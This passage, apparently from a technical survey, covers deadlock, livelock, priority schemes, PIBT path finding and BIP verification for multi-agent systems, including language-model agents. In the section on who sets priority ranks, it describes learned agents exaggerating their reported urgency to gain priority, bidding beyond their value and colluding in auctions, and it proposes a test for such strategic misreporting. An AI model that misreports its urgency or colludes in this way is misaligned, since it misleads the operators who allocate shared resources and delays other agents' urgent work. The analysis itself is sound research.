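For pools of identical units, a loop does not prove a deadlock, because an agent outside the loop may return a unit that breaks it. Coffman and colleagues describe a test that resembles the banker's search but uses agents' current requests instead of their possible future ones. They assume that any agent whose request fits in the free pool will finish and return what it holds, and they repeat this step until no more requests fit. The agents left over are deadlocked. Suppose C did receive its extra slot and B has finished, leaving 4 free.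 If A now requests 5 and C requests 6, both are deadlocked, but if A requests only 4, neither agent is deadlocked.

The graph contains only the waits that the lock service records. An agent that sleeps and retries later, or waits for another agent's message, adds no arrow to the graph.

Once the service finds a deadlock, it has to choose a victim, an agent to abort so that its resources are free for the others. Coffman and colleagues mention aborting every deadlocked task, aborting them one at a time until the rest can continue, and searching for the least disruptive set of resources to take back. They suggest that the measure of disruption should reflect how long a task has been running and perhaps its priority. For a language model, it would make sense to count the tokens used and any irreversible actions taken.

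Lyu and colleagues traced one such case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software in containers. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version, while the other was setting up a trial copy of one of those services. Both began by reading widely and kept their read locks. After about 16 seconds, each tried to write to something the other had read-locked. The detector chose the second agent as the victim. That agent had to wait for the repair to finish and then redo all its work, and the pair took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other.

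### Wait-die and wound-wait

Database systems also use two rules that prevent circular waits by comparing ages. Each transaction (a group of reads and writes that should take effect as a unit) receives a timestamp when it starts. Özsu and Valduriez (1998), in *Distributed DBMS*, define what happens when one transaction requests a lock that another holds:

| | Older transaction makes the request | Younger transaction makes the request |
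|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | It waits | It aborts and restarts |
| Wound-wait | The younger holder aborts | It waits |

Under wait-die, a transaction waits only for younger ones, so a loop of waits would contain a transaction older than itself, which is impossible. Under wound-wait, a transaction waits only for older ones, and the same argument rules out a loop.

Suppose A started before B, and A holds R while B holds D. Under wait-die, A requests D and waits. When B requests R, it aborts and releases D, which A can then take. Under wound-wait, A's request for D aborts B immediately. Both rules abort B here, but they differ when no deadlock would occur. If B requests R while A is using it, wait-die aborts B unnecessarily, while wound-wait lets it wait. If A requests D while B is using it, wound-wait is the rule that aborts B unnecessarily.

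Huang and Jain (2020), in *Transactions and Concurrency II*, stress that a restarted transaction must keep its original timestamp. It then eventually becomes the oldest transaction, which neither rule ever aborts. This prevents starvation, provided that transactions finish.

Huang and Jain also point out that these rules abort many transactions. The problem could be worse for learned agents, which may hold locks for minutes. Under wait-die, a young agent that restarts at once may abort again because the older agent still holds the lock it needs. Wound-wait avoids this repetition because the restarted agent waits, but it may interrupt an agent partway through a change.

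### What an abort costs

A database can abort a transaction with little loss because the transaction usually lasts milliseconds and the database can undo its writes. Aborting an agent may waste minutes of inference. Zheng and colleagues add that killing an agent's process destroys the agent's context, meaning everything it has read and worked out so far.

Undoing the agent's actions can be even harder. Lyu and colleagues point out that a command to a running cluster takes effect immediately, and that releasing the agent's locks does not reverse it. Some actions can be reversed if the system has prepared for it, but nobody can recall a payment or an email.

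A restarted agent may also behave differently. When Zheng and colleagues ran an agent three times on the same task, it changed different files and took between 222 and 402 seconds. A restarted database transaction runs the same code again and usually makes much the same requests. An agent that restarts after a deadlock over R and D may request different locks, which could avoid the conflict or create a new one.

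Concurrency control may add fewer tokens than people fear. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* reports that locking multiplied token use by at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An optimistic scheme, which repeats conflicting work, added about 8% on one workload. These figures exclude damage from actions that an abort cannot reverse. For agents that act on live systems, that damage may matter more than token use.

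### Livelock

Breaking deadlocks carelessly can produce livelock. Suppose agent A takes resource R and agent B takes resource D. Each is refused the other's resource, so both release what they hold and start again at the same moment. They can repeat this forever. The problem does not appear in a wait-for graph, because neither agent is waiting. Random delays make endless repetition unlikely, and a fixed order between the agents rules it out.

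Agents that keep correcting their work can also livelock. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. The system notifies each agent when the other changes a value. If both values start at 8, both agents write 4, receive notifications, write 2, and so on. Both would have finished if either had gone first. If the system ranks the agents in advance and notifies only the lower-ranked one, the higher-ranked agent writes once, the other corrects its own value, and both stop.

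*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes livelock from oscillation, a recurring pattern that blocks progress. For example, a controller may resolve one deadlock by reversing which robot waits for which, but this may cause a second deadlock, and resolving that one brings back the first.

### Language models as dining philosophers

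The standard illustration of deadlock is Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. The philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork, nobody can eat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to language models in *DPBench*.

In each episode, copies of one model played all the philosophers, usually five, for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release whatever it held, or wait. It knew who held its two forks and how often it had eaten. If two agents grabbed the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. An agent with both forks ate automatically and then released them. The agents either all moved at once or took turns.

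Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a deadlock when agents held every fork but nobody had two, or when an episode ran out of time before everyone had eaten enough. This definition is broader than the usual one, because an agent in the blocked state could still release its fork on the next move. The results below are for five agents without messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Deadlock, all move at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Episodes per condition |
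|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 30 |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 30 |

When all agents moved at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the random one. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they may all reach for the same side, which random agents rarely do. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still produced more meals per step than random play.

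Taking turns removes this symmetry, but Claude and Grok still failed. In Claude's failed episodes, about 36% of moves were WAIT, compared with about 11% for Gemini in the same setting. Until time ran out, Claude's agents alternated between waiting and making grabs that achieved nothing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari call these failures "timeout deadlocks" and distinguish them from circular waits. A coordination constraint could not have fixed this because it cannot make an agent act.

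They then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, with all agents moving at once:

| Change | Deadlock | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 30 |
| Prompt without a goal | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) | 20 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 20 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 20 |
| Resource-ordering prompt | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 20 |
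| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 30 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 20 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 20 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 20 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 20 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 30 |

The resource-ordering prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This amounts to a fixed order on the forks. If fork i lies to the right of philosopher i, and both are numbered from 0 to 4, every agent first takes whichever of its two forks comes earlier in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. The earlier proof therefore applies if all the agents obey. The prompt produced the most meals per step of any change at five agents, but distributed them the least evenly of all the prompts.

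Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their results show that the protocol matters a great deal for Gemini, but not that the model is unimportant. GPT-5.2 and Gemini deadlocked at clearly different rates under the same protocol, and only Gemini received the new prompts and extra rounds of messages.

A result of 0% does not show that a prompt works as reliably as an enforced rule. With no deadlocks in 20 episodes, the confidence interval allows a true rate of up to 16.1%. If the true rate were 1%, 20 episodes would pass without a deadlock about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but a thousand episodes would produce about ten deadlocks. The evidence may be even weaker, because meals per step were identical across the 20 resource-ordering episodes, so these were probably close copies rather than 20 independent tests. If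 the environment rejected out-of-order grabs, the proof would rule out the blocked state even for random agents.

The messages were not binding either. With three rounds, Gemini's agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each agent's deviations were independent of the others', all five would do what they had announced in only about 26% of steps (0.762⁵). This did no visible harm because the blocked state occurs only when every agent follows the same pattern, so one agent can prevent it by deviating. But one broken promise could cause data loss in a system that relied on such promises to stop two agents writing to the same file. The three rounds also required four to five times as many model calls.

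The fall from 90% to 10% with ten agents is harder to explain. At any group size, there are exactly two fully blocked arrangements: either all agents hold only their left forks or all hold only their right forks. If one blocked agent holds only its left fork, its right-hand neighbour must be holding the fork between them, which is that neighbour's left fork, and the same applies to each agent around the table. This contradicts Hasan and BusiReddyGari's suggestion that the fully blocked configuration is one specific arrangement among five agents but "one of many" among ten.

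A larger group needs more agents to line up, but this may not explain so large a fall. Suppose the agents choose independently and mostly favour the same side. If a group has only one chance to block, doubling its size squares the probability of blocking, so 90% falls to 81%, not 10%. If it has 30 independent chances, a 90% rate over the episode means about 7.4% per chance. Doubling the group then reduces this to about 0.55% per chance, or 15% over the episode, which fits the data.

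Gemini's groups of five averaged only about four meals in 30 steps, so most of them probably blocked early, after few chances. If so, something else must have changed. The prompt tells each agent how many philosophers there are, and Gemini may play differently when told there are ten. The released logs contain every move, so checking them could settle the question.

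## Priorities and the order in which agents yield

Wound-wait ranks transactions by age, and Lyu and colleagues' remedy for livelock ranks agents in advance. Both rely on priorities, which, unlike locks, cannot create a deadlock, because a priority holds an action back only while a higher-ranked action is possible.

### Why a priority cannot create a deadlock

Gössler and Sifakis (2005), in *Composition for Component-Based Modeling*, define a priority as a strict partial order ≺ on actions. This means that no action ranks below itself, and that if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. Some pairs of actions may have no ranking at all. If E(s) is the set of actions enabled in state s, the priority allows

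K(s) = {a ∈ E(s) : there is no b ∈ E(s) with a ≺ b}.

Adding a priority to a system with no deadlocks does not create any. In any state s that the system can reach, at least one action a₁ is enabled. If no enabled action ranks above a₁, the priority allows it. Otherwise, some enabled action a₂ ranks above a₁, perhaps another action a₃ ranks above a₂, and so on. No action can appear twice in this sequence, because it would then rank below itself. Since E(s) is finite, the sequence must end at an action with no enabled action above it, which is therefore in K(s). A priority adds no new reachable states, so the argument covers every state the restricted system can reach.

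Mutual exclusion, by contrast, can cause deadlock. When A holds the repository R and B holds the deployment slot D, it forbids the only two moves left, A taking D and B taking R. But a priority cannot replace the lock, because it permits a harmful action when no better one is enabled. Gössler and Sifakis therefore need a separate check that their systems never reach a state where only illegal actions remain.

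The proof also fails if the ranking contains a loop. Suppose one team ranks A's fix above B's configuration change and another team ranks them the other way round. Each ranking is harmless alone, but together they block both actions. A designer can check for loops before the agents start. At run time, the component that applies the priority needs an accurate list of enabled actions. If the list still includes a request from an agent that has crashed, the component may block the others while it waits for an action that will never happen.

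A priority can also remove a deadlock. *Building Distributed Controllers for Systems with Priorities* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) uses priorities this way in BIP, a framework for building systems from components. For A and B, a suitable rule is that an agent holding one of the two resources outranks an agent holding neither. Once A has R, its request for D takes priority over B's, so A gets both.

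This works only if A has already requested D when B asks for it. If A takes R and then thinks about the bug for ten minutes before requesting D, B's request for D is the only one enabled, and the deadlock returns despite the priority.

### Starvation, ageing and rotation

A priority can still starve B if A always outranks it and always has another task. Ageing prevents this by raising a request's rank as it waits. Suppose A's requests start five ranks above B's, and every waiting request rises one rank per minute. If A makes a request x minutes after B, that request stays 5 − x ranks above B's while both wait, so it can overtake B's only if A makes it within five minutes of B's. After that, the number of requests ahead of B's can only fall.

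Rotation gives each agent a turn in a fixed cycle. With n agents, each using R for at most h minutes, no agent waits longer than (n − 1)h minutes. For 20 agents and a limit of 4 minutes, the longest wait is 76 minutes. Rotation is simpler than ageing but ignores urgency. Both need a limit on how long an agent can keep R, because if A never releases R, B cannot use it, however the agents are ranked.

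### Priority inversion and inheritance

Locks can make a high-priority task wait for a lower-priority one, a problem called priority inversion. Suppose a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs, and a medium-priority task that does not need the lock then takes over the processor. The low-priority task cannot run to release the lock, so the high-priority task has to wait for the medium-priority one. If medium-priority work keeps arriving, the wait has no limit.

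In 1997, priority inversion caused the computer on the Mars Pathfinder lander to begin restarting itself days after touchdown. A low-priority task that collected weather data held a lock needed by the high-priority task that managed the data bus, and medium-priority work kept the weather task from running and releasing the lock. When the bus task missed its deadline, a watchdog timer reset the computer. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent up a change that switched on priority inheritance for the lock.

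Under priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes the highest priority of any task waiting for it:

effective priority = max(own priority, priorities of the tasks waiting for the lock).

On Pathfinder, the weather task could then run ahead of the medium-priority work, release the lock and return to its usual priority. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) traces the method to 1990 work on resource scheduling by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky.

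The same inversion could occur among language-model agents that share a queue for model calls. If a low-priority agent holds R while medium-priority agents fill the queue, an urgent agent waiting for R is stuck behind all of them. Priority inheritance would move the holder's calls forward, but whoever runs the queue must know which agent holds R, and an outside company that runs the model usually does not. Even with inheritance, the urgent agent must wait for the holder to finish, which may take minutes.

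### PIBT on a small grid

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) applies priority inheritance to moving robots. In multi-agent path finding, each agent has a goal on a map whose cells are the shared resources. At every timestep, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two agents may not occupy the same cell or swap places.

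The algorithm, PIBT, plans one timestep at a time:

1. It adds 1 to the priority of each agent that is not at its goal. An agent at its goal drops to a fraction below 1. Each agent has a different fraction, which prevents ties.
2. The agents choose in order of priority. Each agent ranks its own cell and the neighbouring cells by distance to its goal, and reserves the nearest one still available.
3. If an agent that has not yet chosen is standing on the reserved cell, it inherits the higher priority and must choose next.
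4. If the pushed agent finds a cell, both moves stand. If it finds none, it stays where it is, and the agent that pushed it tries its own next choice. This is the backtracking.

Take a map of five cells, where # is a wall:

```
a b c
d e #
```

Agents 1, 2 and 3 stand on a, b and c, and their goals are b, c and d. Agent 1 has the highest priority, followed by agent 2.

Agent 1 reserves b and pushes agent 2. Agent 2 reserves c and pushes agent 3, which has nowhere to go because b and c are both reserved. Agent 3 therefore stays on c, and agent 2 tries again. It cannot stay on b or swap places with agent 1, so it reserves e, which is free. Agents 1 and 2 then move to b and e.

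Agent 1 is now at its goal, so its priority drops. On the next step, agent 2 pushes it back to a and returns to b. Agent 2 now wants to enter c, but agent 3 can leave c only through b, and the two cannot swap. Agent 2 stays on b, its second choice, and agent 3 stays on c. Both priorities rise by 1 at every step, so agent 2 always outranks agent 3 and no agent moves again. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) notes that PIBT cannot resolve a dead end when the order of priorities never changes.

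Replacing the wall with an open cell, f, fixes the problem. When agent 2 pushes agent 3 on the first step, agent 3 moves to f. Agents 1 and 2 reach their goals at once, and agent 3 reaches d two steps later.

Okumura and colleagues proved that this works in general if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a simple cycle, a loop that visits no cell twice. Consider the agent with the highest priority and the cell it wants. The agents it pushes can move around the loop until one finds a free cell or takes the cell that the first agent is leaving. The top agent therefore always gets its first choice. If the longest shortest path on the map has length diam(G), the agent reaches its goal within diam(G) steps. Its priority then drops, and another agent becomes the top one. With n agents, each reaches its goal at least once within

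diam(G) × n

steps. On the open 2 × 3 grid, that is 3 × 3 = 9 steps.

The theorem does not guarantee that all agents will be at their goals at the same time. Okumura and colleagues tested ten benchmark maps, and almost none met the cycle condition. The theorem also assumes that an agent can leave its cell as soon as another pushes it. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a robot that must first turn may not leave in time, so PIBT needs changes for such robots.

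### Learned policies behind a PIBT filter

Many researchers now train neural networks to choose the moves. A network takes the area around an agent as input and outputs a probability for waiting and for moving in each of four directions. Agents may choose conflicting moves, so the system needs a filter. The simplest filter makes the conflicting agents wait, but they may wait forever if they keep proposing the same moves.

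Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, used PIBT as the filter instead. They randomly sample a ranking of each agent's five actions from the network's probabilities and give PIBT this ranking in place of the distances. An agent that cannot take its first choice can therefore take its second instead of stopping. They tested MAGAT, an existing trained network, on a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles in 10% of the cells, and counted a run as successful if all agents ended at their goals.

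| Agents | MAGAT, simple filter | MAGAT, PIBT filter | PIBT with distances, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | not run | 0% | 55% |

Both MAGAT columns used the same network, so the filter accounts for the difference between them. But in crowded settings, PIBT did better with plain distances than with the network. The network had an advantage when the distances were inaccurate. Random errors of up to 10% in the distances made plain PIBT fail but did not affect MAGAT, which did not use the distances.

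The filter prevents collisions however the network ranks the moves, because PIBT never gives two agents the same cell and can always let every agent wait. The proof that agents reach their goals does not carry over, because it relies on the top agent's first choice being a step towards its goal, and the network's top-ranked moves may send the agent back and forth. An agent loses its high priority only when it reaches its goal, so a wandering agent can keep top priority indefinitely and prevent the others from getting their turn. Veerapaneni and colleagues say that the filter gives no theoretical guarantee of success.

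They restored a guarantee with LaCAM, a method that searches through arrangements of all the agents. The network affects only the order in which LaCAM tries the arrangements. Since LaCAM would eventually try them all, it finds a solution whenever one exists. But it needs a central planner and can take a long time. With the MAGAT network, LaCAM solved 87% of runs with 200 agents and none with 300. With accurate distances and no network, it solved every run at both sizes.

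A second study, *Work Smarter Not Harder* (Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), covered 27 maps and more than 3,000 test cases. With the PIBT filter, a network trained for four minutes clearly outperformed EPH, one of the strongest learned methods at the time. With the simple filter, even networks trained on about 100 times as much data did poorly on most maps. The results with the PIBT filter closely tracked those of plain PIBT, so the network may have learned little more than to head for the goal. In the most common failure, an agent resting at its goal blocked another, which moved back and forth. Avoiding this requires planning several steps ahead, which a filter that resolves one step at a time cannot do.

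The largest comparison, in Choe's *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026), involves 10,000 agents. Agents receive a new goal whenever they reach one, so Choe measures goals reached per timestep rather than a success rate. SILLM, a 2025 system by Jiang and colleagues, combines learned preferences with PIBT. Choe's policy chooses moves without PIBT, and the simulator cancels any that conflict.

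| Layout | PIBT with distances | SILLM with distances | Best SILLM version | Choe's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 19.07 | 27.27 | 42.25 | 42.31 |
| Sorting centre | 32.48 | 42.91 | 43.98 | 44.20 |
| Berlin | 14.92 | 19.16 | 30.02 | 32.99 |
| Paris | 15.39 | 18.68 | 30.89 | 33.17 |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 46.52 | 53.73 | 53.73 | 54.19 |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 30.19 | 44.09 | 44.15 | 47.52 |

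SILLM with distances reached 15% to 46% more goals than plain PIBT. On most layouts, the best versions also use extra route guidance, which helps even without learning. On the Berlin map, PIBT with congestion-aware routes and no neural network reached 27.12 goals per step.

None of these figures compares the same policy with and without PIBT at 10,000 agents. Choe's results show, however, that a learned policy can match the best filtered one if it already accounts for competition for cells. But the total can be high even if an agent never arrives, and Choe leaves fairness between agents to future work.

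Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that the PIBT filter often improved results, but that a network called MAPF-GPT-85M did worse with it in mazes with few agents. They suggest this happens because the network takes its own past actions as input and the filter has replaced some of them. If so, any enforcement that silently changes an agent's actions could cause the same problem.

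Vyaltsev and colleagues' own network, whose agents exchange messages, solved maps with up to 5,000 agents without PIBT when obstacles filled at most 20% of the cells. At 30%, it failed with 2,000 agents or more. In these runs, the simulator still filtered moves by turning every conflicting one into a wait.

Researchers are also adapting the filter itself. *PRIMAL3* (2026) recommends that the filter keep priorities from one timestep to the next and use the network's second and third choices. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) adds a rule to address loops. If the filter's output would return the agents to an earlier arrangement, the system temporarily forbids one of the moves responsible and requests a different arrangement.

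### Who sets the rank

PIBT bases priority on how long an agent has been travelling, which the system can measure. Urgency is harder to measure, because agent A may be the only one that knows its bug fix is holding up customers. The simplest approach is to ask each agent how urgent its task is.

When agents report their own urgency to get priority, they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an agent loses c units of value for each minute it waits, and it waits W(r) minutes if it reports urgency r. A higher report means a shorter wait, so the total loss, c × W(r), is lowest at the highest report allowed. This is true for any positive c, so even agents with trivial tasks benefit from reporting the maximum. If they all do so, the reports no longer contain any information about which tasks are more urgent.

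A learned agent can exaggerate its priority without intending to deceive. If training rewards finishing quickly, runs in which the agent reports a higher priority earn more reward, so training makes such reports more common. Exaggeration cannot cause two agents to write to R at once, because the lock does not depend on the reports, but it can delay urgent work and starve honest agents.

Language models' statements about their own plans are unreliable. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining-philosophers tests, Gemini's agents departed from their announced moves about a quarter of the time. This is only weak evidence that agents would exaggerate their urgency, since a model may break a plan without trying to gain from it. A direct test would give agents tasks with known deadlines and ask how urgent each task is. The answer would decide which agent goes first in half of the runs and have no effect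 in the other half. If agents reported higher urgency only when it helped them, that would be evidence of strategic misreporting.

The simplest remedy is for an operator to fix the ranks. Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Coordination*, describe a language in which each agent's specification can include a priority number, with 0 the highest. If two actions conflict, the system can drop the lower-ranked agent's action, and that agent may try again a few steps later. An agent with no declared number gets the top rank by default, which would be a poor choice if agents could write their own specifications. Fixed ranks require someone to know in advance whose work matters most. They also require identities that agents cannot forge, and ageing to prevent starvation.

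Another remedy is a budget of priority credits. Suppose each agent receives ten credits a week and spends some whenever it wants to go first. If agent A spends all ten on a routine change on Monday, it has none left for an outage on Thursday. This discourages exaggeration, so an agent's spending is some evidence of urgency. It works only if the agent expects to need credits later. An agent that exists for a single task has no reason to save, so the credits should belong to the team or user that launched it. This also prevents a team from getting more credits by launching more agents.

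Agents can bid for priority in an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose going first is worth $8 to A and $5 to B. If both bid what it is worth to them, A wins and pays $5. If B instead bids $10, it wins but pays $8 for something worth $5 to it. Let v be what going first is worth to an agent, and p the highest bid by anyone else. An agent that bids v wins when p is below v, which is when winning is profitable. Bidding more than v can only add wins that lose money, and bidding less can only give up profitable wins. Bidding v is therefore the best strategy whatever the others bid.

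The proof shows the best strategy for an agent whose objective includes the payment, but a learned agent may not follow it. If its reward counts finished tasks but not spending, it has an incentive to bid as much as its account allows. Agents may also collude to keep prices low, and a rich team can outbid a poor one every time.

Auctions become more complicated when an agent needs several resources. A needs both R and D to deploy, so winning only one is worth nothing to it. If the two are sold separately, A has to guess whether it will win one before deciding what to bid for the other. Selling them in bundles avoids this, but m resources can form 2ᵐ − 1 different bundles, which is 1,023 for ten resources.

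## Building a correct system from separate parts

Two rules that are each free of deadlock can deadlock together. If only the repository R has a lock, the agent that holds R needs only the deployment slot D to finish, and it can always take D. A lock on D alone is harmless for the same reason. But if both have locks, agent A can hold R while agent B holds D, and neither can proceed because each needs what the other holds.

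Let K₁(s) and K₂(s) be the actions that the locks on R and D allow in joint state s. The agents must respect both locks, so they may take only the actions in K₁(s) ∩ K₂(s). In the state where A holds R and B holds D,

K₁(s) = {A takes D}, K₂(s) = {B takes R}, K₁(s) ∩ K₂(s) = ∅.

Either lock alone lets one agent proceed, but the two together block both agents. Rules meant to prevent deadlock can conflict in the same way. Agents avoid deadlock if they all take R before D, or if they all take D before R. If A's team picks one order and B's team picks the other, the deadlock comes back.

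Adding a second rule preserves mutual exclusion, because the rule only removes actions and anything the first rule made impossible stays impossible. But freedom from deadlock depends on all the rules in force, and a new rule may remove the last action available in some state. Anyone who combines parts that each work alone must therefore check the combination for deadlocks, or combine the parts in a way that cannot produce any.

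### BIP and D-Finder

Basu, Bensalem and colleagues (2011), in *Rigorous Component-Based System Design Using the BIP Framework*, describe a method that combines the parts first and checks them afterwards. BIP stands for behaviour, interaction and priority, the three layers of a BIP model:

- **Behaviour:** each component is an automaton with named ports, which are the actions it can take jointly with other components.
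- **Interaction:** connectors list the ports that act together. In a rendezvous, all the listed ports must be ready. In a broadcast, one port starts and any others that are ready join in. A connector can also have a condition that must be true.
- **Priority:** rules choose between interactions that are possible at the same time. These rules cannot create a deadlock.

In a BIP model of the two agents, R is a component with two states, free and taken, and it offers its "take" port only when it is free. One connector joins this port to A's "take R" port, and another joins it to B's. Each connector is a rendezvous, which requires both of its ports to be ready, so A and B can never both hold R. This holds by construction, whatever A and B do internally, because components affect each other only through connectors. The interaction is also a single indivisible step, so no other agent can take R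 between the check that it is free and the grant.

The connectors do not prevent deadlock. When A holds R and B holds D, neither resource offers its "take" port, and no interaction is possible. BIP therefore comes with a checker called D-Finder. Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013), in *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, explain how it avoids visiting every joint state. It computes three conditions:

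- CI, which limits the states each component can reach on its own;
- II, which limits the combinations of states that the connectors permit;
- DIS, which describes the states in which no interaction is possible.

If no state satisfies CI ∧ II ∧ DIS, the system has no deadlock.

For A and B, the state in which A holds R and B holds D satisfies all three conditions. Suppose the designer builds "take R before D" into both agents' automata. By CI, an agent that holds D also holds R, and by II, only one agent holds R. If an agent holds R, D is either free or held by the same agent, so that agent can continue. If no agent holds R, either agent can take it. No state now satisfies the formula, which proves that the deadlock cannot occur.

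CI and II may admit states that the system never reaches, so D-Finder can raise a false alarm. When it does, it tightens the conditions or searches for a run that leads to the suspect state. It cannot miss a deadlock that stops the whole system, but DIS covers only these global deadlocks. If A and B block each other permanently while a third agent keeps working, some interaction is still possible, so DIS does not detect the problem.

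### The Dala rover

Bensalem and colleagues applied BIP to Dala, a rover that acted out a Mars mission in which it had to drive to several places, photograph them and send the pictures to an orbiter. The lowest layer of its software consists of modules for tasks such as reading the laser scanner or steering around obstacles. A higher-level program sends requests to these modules. Because people write that program by hand and make mistakes, the researchers put safety rules into the connectors below it, such as that the rover may not start driving before it has received a speed setting or drive while communicating with the orbiter. When a request would break a rule, the connectors either reject it or abort the activity it conflicts with. They do this regardless of who sends the request, so the rules would also hold if a language model sent it.

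D-Finder checked 13 modules one at a time, taking between 14 seconds and 14 minutes for each. The largest combination it proved free of deadlock had five modules, with 171 components, 732 interactions and about 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ states. That check took five minutes. Basu and colleagues modelled eight modules, with 268 components and 1,141 connectors, and report a proof for a group of three. The 13 modules have 454 components in total, so the five-module proof covers well under half of this layer as a combined system.

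D-Finder also found real deadlocks. In the module that steers around obstacles, four parts (two of them timers) could each end up waiting for the next. The researchers fixed this by letting one timer skip a tick.

A safety rule caused another deadlock. The steering module reads an obstacle map from the mapping module, and the rule forbade it to read a map that was five or more ticks old. When the map reached that age, the steering module stopped. The modules' timers had to tick together, so the shared clock and the mapping module stopped too. The researchers first added a connector that aborted the drive when the map was too old, but this also deadlocked because a drive that was already aborting could not accept a second abort. In the version that worked, the steering module always continues its cycle, and the connector aborts the drive only if one is running. A rule that blocks an action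 is safer to add if the component can still do something else.

The engine that runs a BIP model works out every possible interaction at each step. On Dala, this took about ten times as much processor time as the original software, 279 seconds compared with 27. BIP added only about four seconds to the mission, which lasted about four and a half minutes either way, probably because the processors had spare capacity and Dala spent much of the time moving. The researchers left the safety rules out of these timings to make the comparison fair.

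To use BIP with a language model, a designer would have to wrap the model in a small automaton that, for example, sends a request, waits for the reply and reports that it has finished. The proof would then cover any request the automaton can send, but would assume that the model eventually finishes.

### Contracts between vehicles and a runtime

D-Finder must recheck the combined system whenever someone adds a component. Assume-guarantee contracts can avoid this. Each contract guarantees how a component behaves as long as its surroundings meet their own guarantees, and the designer proves once that the guarantees are compatible. Bozga and Sifakis use such contracts to coordinate any number of automated vehicles.

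A central program, the runtime, keeps track of where the vehicles are. In each cycle, it grants each vehicle a free space, which is a length of road f ahead of it on its route. Let v be the vehicle's speed and B(v) the distance it needs to stop. During the cycle, the vehicle travels a distance δ and reaches a new speed v′. Its contract is:

- **Assume:** v ≥ 0 and B(v) ≤ f.
- **Guarantee:** v′ ≥ 0, δ ≥ 0 and δ + B(v′) ≤ f.

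In other words, a vehicle that can stop within its free space at the start of a cycle can still do so at the end. The runtime then grants new free spaces f′ under its own contract:

- **Assume:** every vehicle has stayed within its space, and the unused parts, of length f − δ, do not overlap.
- **Guarantee:** f′ ≥ f − δ for every vehicle, and the new spaces do not overlap.

Together, the contracts preserve the invariant that every vehicle can stop within its free space and no two free spaces overlap. Suppose this is true at the start of a cycle. The vehicles' guarantee gives B(v′) ≤ f − δ, and the runtime's guarantee gives f − δ ≤ f′, so B(v′) ≤ f′ at the start of the next cycle. The runtime also guarantees that the new spaces do not overlap. If the invariant is true when the vehicles start, it therefore stays true, and the vehicles never collide. The contracts rely on each other, but the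 argument is not circular because each guarantee depends only on what happened before it.

Bozga and Sifakis give a simple speed controller that satisfies the contract. In each cycle, it can accelerate at 2.5 m/s², keep its speed or brake at 3.4 m/s². It picks the fastest option that leaves enough free space to stop afterwards. Suppose a vehicle is driving at 10 m/s with 30 m of free space, and each cycle lasts one second. If it accelerated, it would travel 11.3 m and then need 23.0 m to stop, which is more than 30 m in total. If it keeps its speed, it travels 10 m and then needs 10² / (2 × 3.4) = 14.7 m to stop, for a total of 24.7 m, so it keeps its speed. It then has 20 m left. If the runtime cannot grant more space, the vehicle no longer has the 24.7 m it needs to keep its speed, so it brakes.

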